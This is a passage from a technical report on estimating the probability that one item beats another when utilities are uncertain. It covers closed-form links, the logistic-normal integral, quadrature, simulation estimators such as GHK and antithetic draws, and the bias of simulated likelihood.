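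Simpson and Gurevych (2019) chose probit noise for this reason in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, which estimates utilities from crowd workers' labels. A logistic link would have required a further approximation to predict a label. Their normal densities describe the model's remaining uncertainty about each item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the formula with $s = 0$, in a reward model whose spreads describe the uncertainty in human preferences.

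Correlation between the utilities does not complicate the calculation. Their difference is still normal, and Simpson and Gurevych subtract twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances. For the two nearly identical chatbot answers described earlier, this leaves a variance of 0.04 and gives the same probability as before, 0.84. Adding response noise with a total variance of 1 lowers the probability to 0.58, because correlation between the utilities does not reduce the noise from careless choices.

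Exponential noise also gives an exact answer. Its link consists of exponential pieces, and an exponential times a normal density is another normal density, shifted by $v$ and multiplied by a constant. With a noise scale of 1,

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt v}\right) - \tfrac12 e^{v/2-\mu}\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu - v}{\sqrt v}\right) + \tfrac12 e^{v/2+\mu}\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\mu + v}{\sqrt v}\right).$$

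For A and B in the running example, $\mu = 1$ and $v = 4$, and the formula gives 0.663.

### Logistic noise

The usual reward-model loss assumes logistic noise. The sum of a normal variable and a logistic one has no standard distribution, so the likelihood no longer has a closed form. The average of the logistic curve over a normal density is called the logistic-normal integral, and statisticians have worked with it for decades in regressions that allow for differences between people.

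Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, derives an exact value for the integral whenever the mean $\mu$ is a whole multiple of the variance $v$. The simplest case apart from $\mu = 0$ is $\mu = v$, where the preference probability is $1 - \tfrac12 e^{-v/2}$. If A and B each had a spread of 0.707, the variance of their difference would be 1, equal to its mean, and the preference probability would be 0.697. With the actual variance of 4, the nearest exact values are 0.5 at a mean of 0 and 0.932 at a mean of 4. These points are too far apart to determine the value at a mean of 1, but they are good tests for a program that computes the integral.

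An integral with no closed form can still be easy to compute, as $\Phi$ is, even though it has no elementary formula. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) calls the logistic-normal integral analytically intractable, but reports an experiment with 4,000 evaluations at each of 80 spreads for every method it compares.

One accurate method replaces the logistic curve with a weighted sum of normal curves. If $\sigma(x) \approx \sum_i w_i \Phi(c_i x)$, the identity for normal curves applies to every term:

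$$P(A \text{ beats } B) \approx \sum_i w_i\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i\, \mu}{\sqrt{1 + c_i^2 v}}\right).$$

The error in $P$ is at most the largest gap between the logistic curve and its replacement, whatever the means and spreads. Li (2026), in *Certified minimax normal-scale mixtures for the logistic-normal integral*, lists the smallest achievable gaps. One normal curve leaves a gap of 0.0095, two leave 0.0005, and eight leave about 2 in a billion. Monahan and Stefanski published weights for up to eight curves over thirty years ago. Li proves that those weights are the best possible and extends the table to eleven curves.

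### The example of A and B

Each method below gives the probability that A beats B when the utility difference is normal with mean 1 and variance 4. All rows except the second assume logistic noise with a scale of 1.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve at the mean difference, ignoring the spreads | 0.731 |
| Utility densities without response noise | 0.691 |
| The integral itself | 0.648 |
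| Mean divided by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, then the logistic curve | 0.651 |
| Five-point Gauss-Hermite quadrature | 0.652 |
| One normal curve, scaled by 1/1.702 | 0.648 |
| Second-order Taylor correction | 0.549 |

Ignoring the spreads makes the model overconfident because the logistic curve flattens out. At the mean difference of 1, the choice probability is 0.731. It rises by 0.22 to 0.95 when the difference is one standard deviation higher, at 3, but falls by 0.46 to 0.27 when the difference is one standard deviation lower, at −1. Both cases are equally likely, so the average must be below 0.731. The effect grows with the spread. For the same mean, Pirjol's values are 0.721 when the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.697 when it is 1.

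Leaving out the response noise also makes the estimated preference probability too high. Logistic noise has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. Adding it raises the standard deviation of $D + E$ from 2 to 2.70, so the mean of 1 lies 0.37 standard deviations above zero instead of 0.5.

The value 0.651 comes from a popular shortcut with three steps. First, replace the logistic curve by $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,x)$, which has the same slope at zero. Then average that normal curve exactly. Finally, turn the result back into a logistic curve:

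$$P \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

Here the mean shrinks from 1 to 0.624. Most of the error comes from the first step, because a normal curve that matches the slope at zero rises too quickly further out. At a difference of 3, it is nearly two percentage points too high. The scaling of 1/1.702 minimises the largest gap instead, and brings the result to within 0.001 of the integral. The normal curve with this scaling, without the conversion back, is therefore the better choice for a one-line formula.

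Other derivations give slightly different constants. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) matches the logistic distribution to a normal one by mean and variance, then converts back. The direct version of this match replaces the shortcut's $\pi/8$ with $3/\pi^2$ and gives 0.662 for A and B. *Adaptive Covariate Acquisition for Minimizing Total Cost of Classification* (2020) includes the $\pi/8$ curve in a comparison but replaces the logistic curve with a few straight lines, because the integral it needs stops at a finite limit. Each straight piece can be integrated exactly against a normal density.

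The Taylor correction is the one to avoid. It adds half the variance times the link's second derivative at the mean. This works when the variance is small, but the bound on the error grows with the square of the variance. Li reports that this correction is the default in applied causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In Li's simulations, the correction was off by 9 to 25 percentage points, and one of its intervals for a probability extended to 1.06.

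### Quadrature with a handful of points

Quadrature replaces an integral with a weighted sum of function values at chosen points. For integrals against a normal density, the Gauss-Hermite rule chooses points and weights that give exact answers for polynomials up to a certain degree, which is nine with five points. For A and B, the rule evaluates the logistic curve at differences of −4.71, −1.71, 1, 3.71 and 6.71, and gives more than half the weight to the middle point. The result, 0.652, is inexact because five points are too few to capture the bend in the curve.

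That is close to the shortcut's 0.651, but only because the two methods' unrelated errors happen to be about the same size here. Someone who used one method to check the other would be wrongly reassured.

Gauss-Hermite quadrature becomes less accurate as the variance of the difference grows, because the logistic curve looks more like a step on the scale of the density, and polynomials fit steps badly. Li measured the largest error of an 11-point rule as about 10⁻⁷ at a variance of 1 and 0.002 at a variance of 9. With 100 points, the error at a variance of 9 fell below 10⁻⁹.

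A sum over a few evenly spaced points approximates the integral well. For example, the differences −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 are one standard deviation apart. Multiplying the logistic curve at each point by the density there and by the spacing of 2, then adding the results, gives 0.6479, while the true value is 0.6477. Using the 17 integers from −7 to 9 gives 0.6477. This trapezoidal rule is so accurate for smooth curves with vanishing tails that Pirjol uses it, with points 0.1 apart, as the benchmark for his own series.

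Random draws are far less efficient in one dimension. Averaging the logistic curve over random differences would take roughly 4,800 draws to bring the typical error down to that of the five-point rule, and about 88,000 to reach a standard error of 0.001. In Li's timings, a sum of 22 normal curves was more than 380 times as fast as an average over 10,000 draws.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless estimate their one-dimensional integral with random draws because it is difficult to compute analytically. Evaluating the logistic curve 17 times would have given them a practically exact likelihood at typical spreads, with gradients for both means and both spreads. This would have removed sampling noise from the training loss, though the computing time saved would have been negligible compared with the time needed to run their 8-billion-parameter network.

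Training also requires a small relative error in the preference probability, because the loss is the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the difference has a mean of −10 and a variance of 4, and someone picks A. The true probability is 0.00033, but the single normal curve gives 0.00007. The error of 0.00026 is well within the guaranteed bound of 0.0095, yet it raises the loss from 8.0 to 9.6 nats. Adding more normal curves moves the problem to more extreme differences but doesn't remove it, because normal tails eventually become thinner than logistic ones.

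Li removes it with an exact identity. Writing $I(\mu, v)$ for the logistic-normal integral,

$$I(\mu, v) = e^{\mu + v/2}\, I(-\mu - v, v).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $e^{-8}$ times $I(6, 4)$. The factor $I(6, 4)$ is close to 1 and easy to compute accurately, so the penalty is 8 nats plus a small correction. A program should use the right-hand side whenever $\mu$ is below $-v/2$.

### Mixtures and flows

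A normal density has one peak and symmetric tails, which is a poor description of an answer that most readers like and a few detest. A mixture of normals can describe it. Suppose 90 per cent of A's density is normal with mean 1.4 and the remaining 10 per cent is normal with mean −2.6, both with a variance of 0.56. The overall mean is still 1 and the spread is still 1.414. B is unchanged. Without response noise,

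$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = 0.9\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.4}{1.6}\right) + 0.1\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-2.6}{1.6}\right) = 0.73.$$

The single normal density gave 0.69, so two densities with the same mean and spread can lead to noticeably different predictions.

If A and B are both mixtures of $K$ normals and their components are independent, the preference probability is a sum of $K^2$ terms, one for each pair of components. Each term has a closed formula if the response noise is normal or absent. With logistic noise, each term is a logistic-normal integral, so five components per item and eight normal curves per integral require 200 values of $\Phi$. If the components represent types of reader and the same reader judges both answers, A's component determines B's, so the sum has only $K$ terms. Using all $K^2$ would then give the wrong answer.

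A *normalizing flow* is more flexible still. It passes a standard normal variable $z$ through an adjustable, invertible function $T$, which is increasing in the one-dimensional case, and a neural network can learn the shape of $T$. The probability that B's utility lies below $a$ is then $\Phi(T_B^{-1}(a))$, because B's utility is below $a$ exactly when its $z$ is below $T_B^{-1}(a)$. Without response noise, the preference probability is a single integral,

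$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int \Phi\big(T_B^{-1}(T_A(z))\big)\, \phi(z)\, dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The trapezoidal rule handles this well if the flows are smooth. If $T_B$ has no formula for its inverse, a numerical search at each point will find it.

Adding response noise brings back the double integral, since the difference between two flow utilities has no known density in general. Approximating the integral on a grid of 30 values for each item takes 900 evaluations of the link. This is more than normal densities need, but still takes much less compute than a forward pass through a language model.

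### When the dimension grows

Each new dimension multiplies the number of evaluations a grid needs. With 17 points per dimension, a grid needs 289 evaluations in two dimensions, 1.4 million in five, and 2 trillion in ten. Random draws avoid this problem because, in any dimension, the typical error of their average depends on the number of draws and how much the averaged quantity varies.

Correlated utilities are the first case where this can happen. For one pair of normal utilities, correlation changed only a variance. But if the utilities are correlated because both depend nonlinearly on several hidden features of the reader, such as expertise, patience and taste for detail, the integral runs over all of those features. It grows further when many comparisons share one unknown, because their joint probability is no longer the product of their separate probabilities.

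A different difficulty arises when a density is known only through a sampler. For example, a program might simulate a reader's reaction to an answer and return one utility per run, with no way to calculate how probable that utility was. Neither $f_A$ nor $H_B$ can then be evaluated at a chosen point. The integral still exists, but it runs over all the random numbers the simulator uses, possibly thousands.

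Full rankings also add dimensions to the integral. Azari Soufiani and colleagues write the probability of a ranking as a nested integral with one variable per item, in which each item's utility must exceed that of the item ranked just below it. The integral reduces to the Plackett-Luce formula when the utilities are Gumbel, but not when they are normal.

When the utilities are independent, the integral is easier to compute than its number of dimensions suggests, because the ranking can be checked by comparing each item only with its neighbours. For the order A, B, C, the probability that A's utility exceeds $x$ is a known function of $x$. Multiplying it by B's density and integrating from $x$ upwards gives the probability that A beats B and both exceed $x$. Multiplying that by C's density and integrating over all values of $x$ gives the probability of the ranking. With ten items and a grid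 of 200 utility values, this takes nine running sums over 200 numbers, whereas a full ten-dimensional grid would have $200^{10}$ points.

This chain fails when many items have correlated utilities. Connors, Hess and Daly (2012), in *Analytic Approximations for Computing Probit Choice Probabilities*, study a traveller who picks the best of $K$ options with correlated normal utilities. The probability of each choice is a normal integral in $K - 1$ dimensions, which for a pair is the ordinary normal cumulative distribution function. Standard software can compute the integral accurately for up to 25 options, but the running time rises very quickly with the number of options and the accuracy required. The software is too slow for traffic models, which need a great many of these probabilities.

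The integral is usually estimated by sampling, but Connors and colleagues recommend an older approximation by Mendell and Elston. It writes the integral as a product of conditional probabilities and replaces each conditional distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance. In their tests with up to 15 options, it was significantly faster than the best sampling method and about as accurate. So when the utilities are normal, even a multidimensional integral does not always require random draws.

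The table lists a reasonable first choice for each case. Utilities are independent unless it says otherwise.

| Utility densities | Response noise | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent or correlated | None or normal | One value of $\Phi$ |
| Normal, independent or correlated | Exponential | The exact formula with three values of $\Phi$ |
| Normal, independent or correlated | Logistic | Trapezoidal rule, or a sum of about eight normal curves |
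| Gumbel with equal scales | None | The logistic formula |
| Mixtures of $K$ normals | None or normal | $K^2$ values of $\Phi$ |
| Mixtures of $K$ normals | Logistic | $K^2$ logistic-normal integrals |
| One-dimensional flow, or any density with a computable cumulative distribution | None | Quadrature in one dimension |
| One-dimensional flow, or any density that can be evaluated | Any | Quadrature on a two-dimensional grid |
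| Full ranking of independent utilities | None, or already included in the densities | One-dimensional integrals in sequence |
| Best of many correlated normal utilities | None or normal | Mendell-Elston approximation, or random draws |
| Dependence through several hidden variables | Any | Random draws |
| Known only through a sampler | Any | Random draws |

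## Estimating the preference probability with random draws

Each estimator below computes a number from each of $R$ independent draws of the latent quantities, then averages these numbers. If each number has variance $V$, the average has variance $V/R$. The estimators differ in $V$, in bias, and in how smoothly the estimate changes with the model's parameters.

We can compute the preference probability for the A and B example without sampling, so the example is a good test of the sampling estimate. The probability is 0.691 without response noise and 0.648 with logistic noise of scale 1. The five draws from the start of the report gave utility differences of 2.8, −1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4.

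### Counting wins

Lerman and Manski proposed the most direct method in 1981:

1. Draw $a$ from A's density and $b$ from B's. If the model has response noise, draw an error for each item and add it.
2. Record 1 if A's total is higher and 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat $R$ times and average.

The mean is exactly the preference probability $P$, and the variance per draw is $P(1-P)$. For A and B, this variance is 0.213 without response noise and 0.228 with it.

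The method works badly for improbable choices. If the true probability is 0.01, 100 draws have a 37 per cent chance of containing no wins. The estimate is then zero, which makes the log-likelihood of the whole sample minus infinity. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true probability takes 9,900 draws. McFadden (1987), in *A Method of Simulated Moments for Estimation of Discrete Response Models*, reports that Lerman and Manski themselves found that small probabilities required an impractical number of draws.

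The estimate also has no useful gradient. Stern (1995), in *Simulation Based Inference in Econometrics*, notes that it is a step function of the parameters, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. In the five draws, A wins four times. If we keep the underlying random numbers and change only A's mean, the estimate stays at 0.8 for every mean between 0.6 and 2, because no draw changes its winner, and then it jumps. A gradient-based optimiser would therefore not move. Even so, in 2012 Connors and colleagues described win counting as the standard approach in most applications of the probit model. It is easy to program and adequate for forecasting the share of people who will choose a common option.

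### Replacing the count with a logistic curve

McFadden's remedy is to record a number between 0 and 1 instead of a win or a loss:

1. Draw $a$ and $b$.
2. Record $\sigma((a-b)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a scale that the modeller chooses.
3. Repeat and average.

With $\tau = 1$, the five draws give 0.94, 0.27, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.60, which average to 0.67. The estimate is never zero, and it changes smoothly with the means and spreads. If both items' probabilities are estimated from the same draws, the two estimates add up to 1.

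Whether this estimate is biased depends on what the curve represents. If people really choose with logistic noise of scale $\tau$, then $\sigma((a-b)/\tau)$ is the exact probability that a person with utilities $a$ and $b$ picks A. Averaging it over draws is unbiased, and the target is 0.648. It also has a lower variance than drawing the noise and counting wins. Since $\sigma^2 = \sigma - \sigma(1-\sigma)$, the variance of one recorded number at scale 1 is

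$$\operatorname{Var}\sigma(D) = P(1-P) - E[\sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))] = 0.228 - 0.140 = 0.088,$$

where $D = a - b$. The term subtracted is the variance that the random errors would have added, and the formula for the curve removes it.

If the model has no response noise, the curve only smooths the step at zero into a gentle slope. McFadden used it this way because the target was a probit model in which all the randomness is in the utilities. The average is then biased towards one half. For A and B, the true probability is 0.691, but the average tends to 0.648 at scale 1, 0.676 at scale 0.5 and 0.687 at scale 0.25. For small $\tau$ the bias is about $-0.072\,\tau^2$, so halving the scale removes roughly three quarters of it. More draws do not reduce the bias. McFadden therefore calls the estimator only asymptotically unbiased, and requires the scale to shrink towards zero as the data set grows.

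The bias carries over into the fitted utilities. Suppose the spreads are fixed, there is no response noise, and A's true win rate is 69.1 per cent. A fit that smooths with $\tau = 1$ will estimate the difference in means as about 1.3 instead of 1, because the smoothing acts as response noise and a larger difference is needed to produce the same win rate.

Stern suggests treating the logistic noise as part of the model. There is rarely a theoretical reason for utilities to be exactly normal, so adding a logistic error does little harm, and it makes the simulation easier. He and Berkovec did this in a model of retirement decisions. The argument is also convincing for reward models, where logistic noise is already the default. But $\tau$ is then an assumption about people, so changing it to help the optimiser also changes the model.

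### Why a very small scale does not help

The table shows, for A and B, the drawback of making $\tau$ tiny to get a gradient with almost no bias. The gradient is the derivative of the estimate with respect to A's mean. The true value of this derivative without response noise is 0.176.

| Scale $\tau$ | Mean estimate | Variance per draw | Mean gradient | Standard deviation of one draw's gradient | Draws for a 10% error in the gradient |
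|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.08 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.687 | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.29 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 0.691 | 0.205 | 0.176 | 0.75 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.691 | 0.212 | 0.176 | 1.70 | 9,400 |

One draw contributes a gradient of $\sigma'(D/\tau)/\tau$, which peaks at $1/(4\tau)$ when the utilities are tied and is nearly zero when they differ by more than a few multiples of $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.01$ the peak is 25, and only about 4 draws in 100 have utilities within 0.1 of each other. The rest contribute practically nothing, so the average is right but depends on a few near-ties. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to $1/\tau$ and the bias falls in proportion to $\tau^2$, so a moderate $\tau$ usually gives a smaller total error when draws are limited.

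McFadden also warns that a criterion built on smoothed counts can have flat stretches, where a gradient method stalls.

### Drawing some of the randomness and integrating the rest

For A and B without response noise, there is a way to get a smooth estimate without any bias:

1. Draw $a$ from A's density.
2. Record $H_B(a)$, the probability that B's utility falls below $a$.
3. Repeat and average.

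Train (1995), in *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning*, gives a general method that splits the random quantities into two parts, chosen so that the probability of the observed choice has a formula once the first part is known. The method draws the first part at random and uses the formula for the second. The resulting estimate is unbiased by construction, and it is positive and continuous if the formula is.

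In the example, $H_B(a) = \Phi(a/1.414)$. A's five draws of 2.3, 0.1, 1.6, −0.7 and 1.2 give an average of 0.692, which is closer to the true probability than five draws would usually give. The variance per draw is 0.068, about a third of the 0.213 for counting wins. Replacing each win or loss with the probability of a win given $a$ can never raise the variance.

The variance of the estimate depends on which item's utility we draw. If one item's variance were 3.6 and the other's 0.4, the preference probability would be unchanged, since the two still add up to 4. But the estimate would have a variance of 0.150 per draw if we drew the utility with the larger variance, and 0.013 if we drew the other. We should therefore draw the utility with the smaller variance and use the formula for the other.

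Averaging the logistic curve is the same method when the response noise is real, since it draws the utilities and integrates over the noise. Train applies the method to choices among several options. In one application, the simulation draws the utilities of all the rejected options, finds the highest, and calculates the probability that the chosen option exceeds it. The estimate has no jumps, but it has kinks where one rejected option overtakes another as the highest. In the other, people's tastes vary and each option also has independent normal noise. The simulation draws one person's tastes and the chosen option's noise, then multiplies the normal probabilities that each other option has lower utility. This estimate is twice differentiable.

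McFadden's unbiased smoothing method for normal utilities uses the same idea. It splits each utility into two normal parts, one of which is independent across items. It then draws the other part and integrates the independent part exactly. If half of each variance in the A and B example goes into the independent part, the variance per draw is again 0.068. If all of each variance goes into it, nothing remains to draw and the result is the exact formula. Stern therefore makes the independent part as large as the covariance matrix allows. But according to Train, finding this split is slow for a general covariance matrix, because the program must repeat the search at every trial value of the parameters. A model with varying tastes avoids the search, because its structure already separates the two parts.

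Importance sampling makes the estimate smooth by drawing from a different density and correcting with a weight. For example, one can draw $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 2 and record $g(d)$, the true density of the difference, divided by the exponential density. Every draw is then a win for A, which helps when wins are rare. The variance here is 0.072. However, the value recorded for a single draw can be as high as 1.08, and separate estimates for A and B need not add up to 1. Stern finds it hard in general to choose a density that keeps the weights bounded, especially when the utilities are strongly correlated.

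### Comparing every draw of A with every draw of B

Suppose we have $m$ draws for each item. Pairing them off gives $m$ comparisons, but there are $m^2$ possible ones:

1. Draw $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ and, independently, $b_1, \ldots, b_m$.
2. Record the share of all $m^2$ pairs in which $a_i$ exceeds $b_j$.

For the five draws, A wins 18 of the 25 comparisons, so the estimate is 0.72. It is unbiased but still a step function, with smaller steps. Sorting the draws first makes the count fast even for large $m$.

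The gain is much smaller than $m^2$ comparisons suggest, because comparisons that share a draw also share its error. The variance is

$$\frac{0.213 + (m-1)(0.068 + 0.068)}{m^2},$$

where each 0.068 is the variance that remains when one utility is known and the formula integrates the other. With 100 draws of each item, the standard error falls from 0.046 to 0.037. For large $m$ the saving in variance approaches 36 per cent. If we average the logistic curve over all pairs instead of counting wins, the saving is only about 7 per cent, because most of the variance already comes from each utility separately.

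The method is worthwhile when drawing a utility takes much more computation than comparing two, as when each draw requires running a slow simulator. It gives the wrong probability when the utilities for A and B are correlated, as for the two nearly identical chatbot answers, because it compares one reader's utility for A with another reader's utility for B.

### Correlated normal utilities and rankings

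The GHK simulator, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, estimates the probability that several correlated normal variables are all positive. The probability of a full ranking has that form. Hajivassiliou and Ruud (1993), in *Classical Estimation Methods for LDV Models Using Simulation*, use rankings under normal noise as their main example.

Add an item C with mean −1 and a spread of 1.414, and keep all three utilities independent so that the arithmetic stays simple. The order A, B, C requires both $U_A - U_B$ and $U_B - U_C$ to be positive. Each difference has mean 1 and variance 4, and their covariance is −2, because B appears in both with opposite signs. The algorithm is:

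1. Calculate the probability that A beats B, which is $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$.
2. Draw the difference $d = U_A - U_B$ from its normal distribution restricted to positive values.
3. Given $d$, the difference $U_B - U_C$ is normal with mean $1 - (d-1)/2$ and variance 3. Calculate the probability that it is positive.
4. Record the product of the two probabilities, repeat and average.

If $d = 2$, B beats C with probability 0.61 and the product is 0.42. If $d = 5$, the probability is only 0.28 and the product is 0.19, because B probably did badly if A leads by that much. The average over draws is 0.419. The variance per draw is about 0.01, compared with 0.24 for counting correct rankings, so GHK needs less than a twentieth as many draws here.

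Each additional item adds a restricted draw and a probability. Correlated utilities change only the covariance matrix of the differences. For a single pair, the algorithm stops at step 1 and gives the exact probability.

The estimate is unbiased and always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Whether it is also smooth in the parameters depends on how the restricted draw is made. In the example, drawing $u$ uniformly between 0.309 and 1 and setting $d = 1 + 2\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$ gives a smooth estimate. Drawing ordinary normal values and discarding the negative ones produces the same distribution, but the estimate then jumps whenever a change in the parameters changes which draws are kept. Stern advises against such rejection methods for this reason.

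Train reports that GHK beat the other simulators in the Monte Carlo comparisons then available, which predate his own method. When a person picks the best of several options, GHK works with each option's difference from the chosen one, so the program must factor a new covariance matrix for each possible choice, while Train's method needs only one factorisation.

### Antithetic pairs

Using each random number twice, once with its sign reversed, reduces the variance with little extra computation. If $z$ is a standard normal draw, the utility differences $1 + 2z$ and $1 - 2z$ have the same distribution. When one is unusually high, the other is unusually low, so averaging their logistic values cancels most of the error. For example, $z = 0.9$ gives differences of 2.8 and −0.8. Their logistic values are 0.94 and 0.31, which average 0.63, close to the true probability of 0.648.

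For A and B, the average of an antithetic pair lies between 0.5 and 0.731 for every $z$. Its variance is 0.005, compared with 0.044 for the mean of two independent draws, so the same amount of computing gives about nine times the precision. Combining antithetic pairs with the exact formula for B's utility also gives a variance of about 0.005 for the noise-free probability.

Pairing draws reduces the variance less when the estimate counts wins. The variance is 0.059 for a pair, compared with 0.107 for two independent draws, because a pair can only produce two wins or one win and one loss.

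Stern notes that a mirrored pair always gives a more accurate estimate than two independent draws if the recorded number only rises or only falls as the random input increases. Otherwise, mirroring can increase the variance. Suppose A is a moderate answer, and readers at both extremes of some taste prefer B. If the probability of choosing A depends only on how far the reader is from the middle, both draws in a pair give the same number. The pair then takes two evaluations to achieve the accuracy of one, and its variance is twice that of two independent draws. When the model includes several hidden features of the reader, it is worth checking a few pairs for a negative correlation before relying on mirrored draws.

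The technique is still in everyday use. Bierlaire's *Antithetic draws* (2025) gives a worked example for Biogeme, a Python package for estimating choice models.

### The number of draws for a given standard error

The standard error of an average of $R$ independent numbers is $s = \sqrt{V/R}$, so

$$R = \frac{V}{s^2}.$$

Cutting the standard error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many draws. The table applies the formula to the A and B example with a target of 0.01.

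| Estimator | Response noise | Variance $V$ | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wins | None | 0.213 | 2,130 |
| Compare all draws of A and B | None | about 0.136 | 1,360 of each item |
| Importance sampling | None | 0.072 | 720 |
| Draw A, integrate B | None | 0.068 | 680 |
| Draw A, integrate B, antithetic | None | 0.005 per pair | about 46 pairs |
| Count wins | Logistic | 0.228 | 2,280 |
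| Average the logistic curve | Logistic | 0.088 | 880 |
| Average the logistic curve, antithetic | Logistic | 0.005 per pair | about 49 pairs |

In practice $V$ is unknown, but it can be estimated by the sample variance of a few hundred trial draws. For antithetic draws, use of the pair averages is necessary when computing this variance, because the two members of a pair are not independent. If an estimator's values always lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 0.25, so 2,500 draws are always enough for a standard error of 0.01. The sample variance can be misleading when the estimator counts wins and wins are rare. If none of 200 trial draws is a win, the sample variance is zero, which wrongly suggests that the estimate has no error.

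A standard error of 0.01 is also far too large for a probability of 0.001, so anyone fitting a likelihood should set $s$ as a fraction of $P$.

### Quasi-random draws

Independent draws leave gaps and clusters by chance. Quasi-random draws are points that a rule spreads evenly over the range of integration. Sándor and Train (2004) explain the two main kinds in *Quasi-Random Simulation of Discrete Choice Models*.

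A Halton sequence starts from the whole numbers written in some base. In base 2, 1, 2 and 3 are written 1, 10 and 11. Reversing the digits and putting them after a binary point gives 0.1, 0.01 and 0.11, which are 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. The sequence continues with 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, so each new point falls in a gap between earlier ones or at the edges. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ turns these points into normal draws. For A and B, the first seven points give a logistic average of 0.666 and the first 63 give 0.650. The errors are 0.018 and 0.002, compared with standard errors of 0.112 and 0.037 for the same numbers of independent draws.

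Each dimension needs a different prime base. This spreads the points evenly along each axis, but they may not fill the space between the axes well, and sequences with similar large bases, such as 17 and 19, are correlated over long stretches. The alternative is a net, a set of points constructed so that boxes of many different shapes but the same volume each contain the same number of points.

Sándor and Train compared these methods on the choices of 538 customers, each of whom picked one of three vehicles. Five tastes varied between customers, so each probability was a five-dimensional integral. They fitted the model ten times with each kind of draw and measured how far the coefficients were from benchmark estimates made with 10,000 independent draws. As a share of the coefficients' ordinary standard errors, the average error was 0.45 with 64 independent draws, between 0.20 and 0.22 with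 64 Halton draws, and 0.155 with 64 points from the best net. One older net did worse than Halton, at 0.32. Matching the best net took 512 independent draws; by the square-root rule, matching the better Halton version would take about 320.

These are errors in coefficients fitted to a single data set, so the saving for one preference probability may differ. *Simulation Based Estimation of Discrete Choice Models* (Greene, 2006) puts the saving from Halton draws at about 90 per cent for one-dimensional integrals in large samples, though quadrature is better still for such integrals.

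The points are not independent, so the formula $\sqrt{V/R}$ does not apply. The usual solution is to randomise the whole set, for instance by shifting every point by the same random amount and subtracting 1 from any value above 1. The spread of the estimates over several such shifts gives a standard error.

### Keeping the same random numbers

Fitting a model requires comparing the preference probability at different parameter values. McFadden draws the random numbers once for each observation and holds them fixed for the rest of the analysis, changing only the means and spreads that turn them into utilities.

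Suppose we want to know how much $P$ rises when A's mean goes from 1 to 1.1. With logistic noise, it rises by 0.014. If we average the logistic curve over fresh draws at each value, the two errors are independent, and reaching a standard error of a tenth of the change takes about 90,000 draws at each value. If we use the same random numbers for both, nearly all of the error cancels in the subtraction, and 34 draws are enough. Sharing random numbers helps less when we count wins without response noise, which still takes about 5,700 draws because only the few draws where the winner changes contribute to the difference.

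Fixed draws also make the simulated objective return the same value each time it is evaluated at the same parameters, so a standard optimiser can converge. The optimum then depends on the draws used, and refitting with a different set shows by how much.

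## Maximising a likelihood that is only estimated

Maximum simulated likelihood replaces each preference probability in the log-likelihood with an average over $R$ draws and maximises the result over the parameters. The averages are unbiased, but their logarithms are biased downward. This bias depends on the spreads, so it changes which parameters fit best.

### The logarithm of an unbiased estimate

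Suppose the true probability is 0.65 and two equally likely estimates are 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is correct, but the average of their logarithms is $\log 0.632$, which is less than $\log 0.65$, because the logarithm falls more when its argument decreases than it rises when its argument increases by the same amount.

For the general case, write the estimate as $\hat P = P(1+e)$. If one draw has variance $V$, the relative error $e$ has mean zero and variance $V/(P^2R)$. Expanding $\log(1+e)$ as $e - e^2/2 + \ldots$ and averaging gives

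$$E[\log \hat P] \approx \log P - \frac{V}{2P^2R}.$$

For A and B with logistic noise, $V$ is 0.088 and $P$ is 0.648, so the log-likelihood is too low by about $0.10/R$ when the person chose A. If the person chose B, $P$ is 0.352, $V$ is the same, and the shortfall is $0.35/R$. The shortfall is larger for surprising choices because the same absolute error is a larger fraction of a small probability.

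The formula is accurate to within about 7 per cent with ten draws but poor with one, where the exact shortfalls are 0.21 and 0.60.

### Why the bias favours narrow densities

The average shortfall, with each choice weighted by its true frequency, is $V/(2P(1-P)R)$, or $0.19/R$ for A and B. It disappears if the spreads are zero, because every draw then gives the same number.

A second model, in which A's utility exceeds B's by exactly 0.609, also predicts that A wins with probability 0.648, so no number of comparisons between A and B could distinguish the two models by their exact likelihoods. But the simulated likelihood favours the second model, which has no spreads, by $0.19/R$ per comparison, entirely because of the draws.

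Simulating the likelihood with too few draws can make a model look identifiable when it isn't. Chiou and Walker, in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods*, give examples with real and synthetic data where parameters appeared well determined even though the model or the data could not determine them. Some results were still misleading with 1,000 draws.

The bias also matters when the data do determine the spread. Suppose A's utility is normal with variance 4, and people compare A equally often with two reference items of known utility, one 3 below A's mean and the other 3 above. With logistic noise, A beats the lower reference 87 per cent of the time and the higher one 13 per cent of the time, and these two rates determine A's mean and variance. By symmetry, simulation leaves the estimated mean correct, but to first order it lowers the estimated variance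 by $4.6/R$. Ten draws per comparison therefore give about 3.5 instead of 4.

### Collapse with one draw

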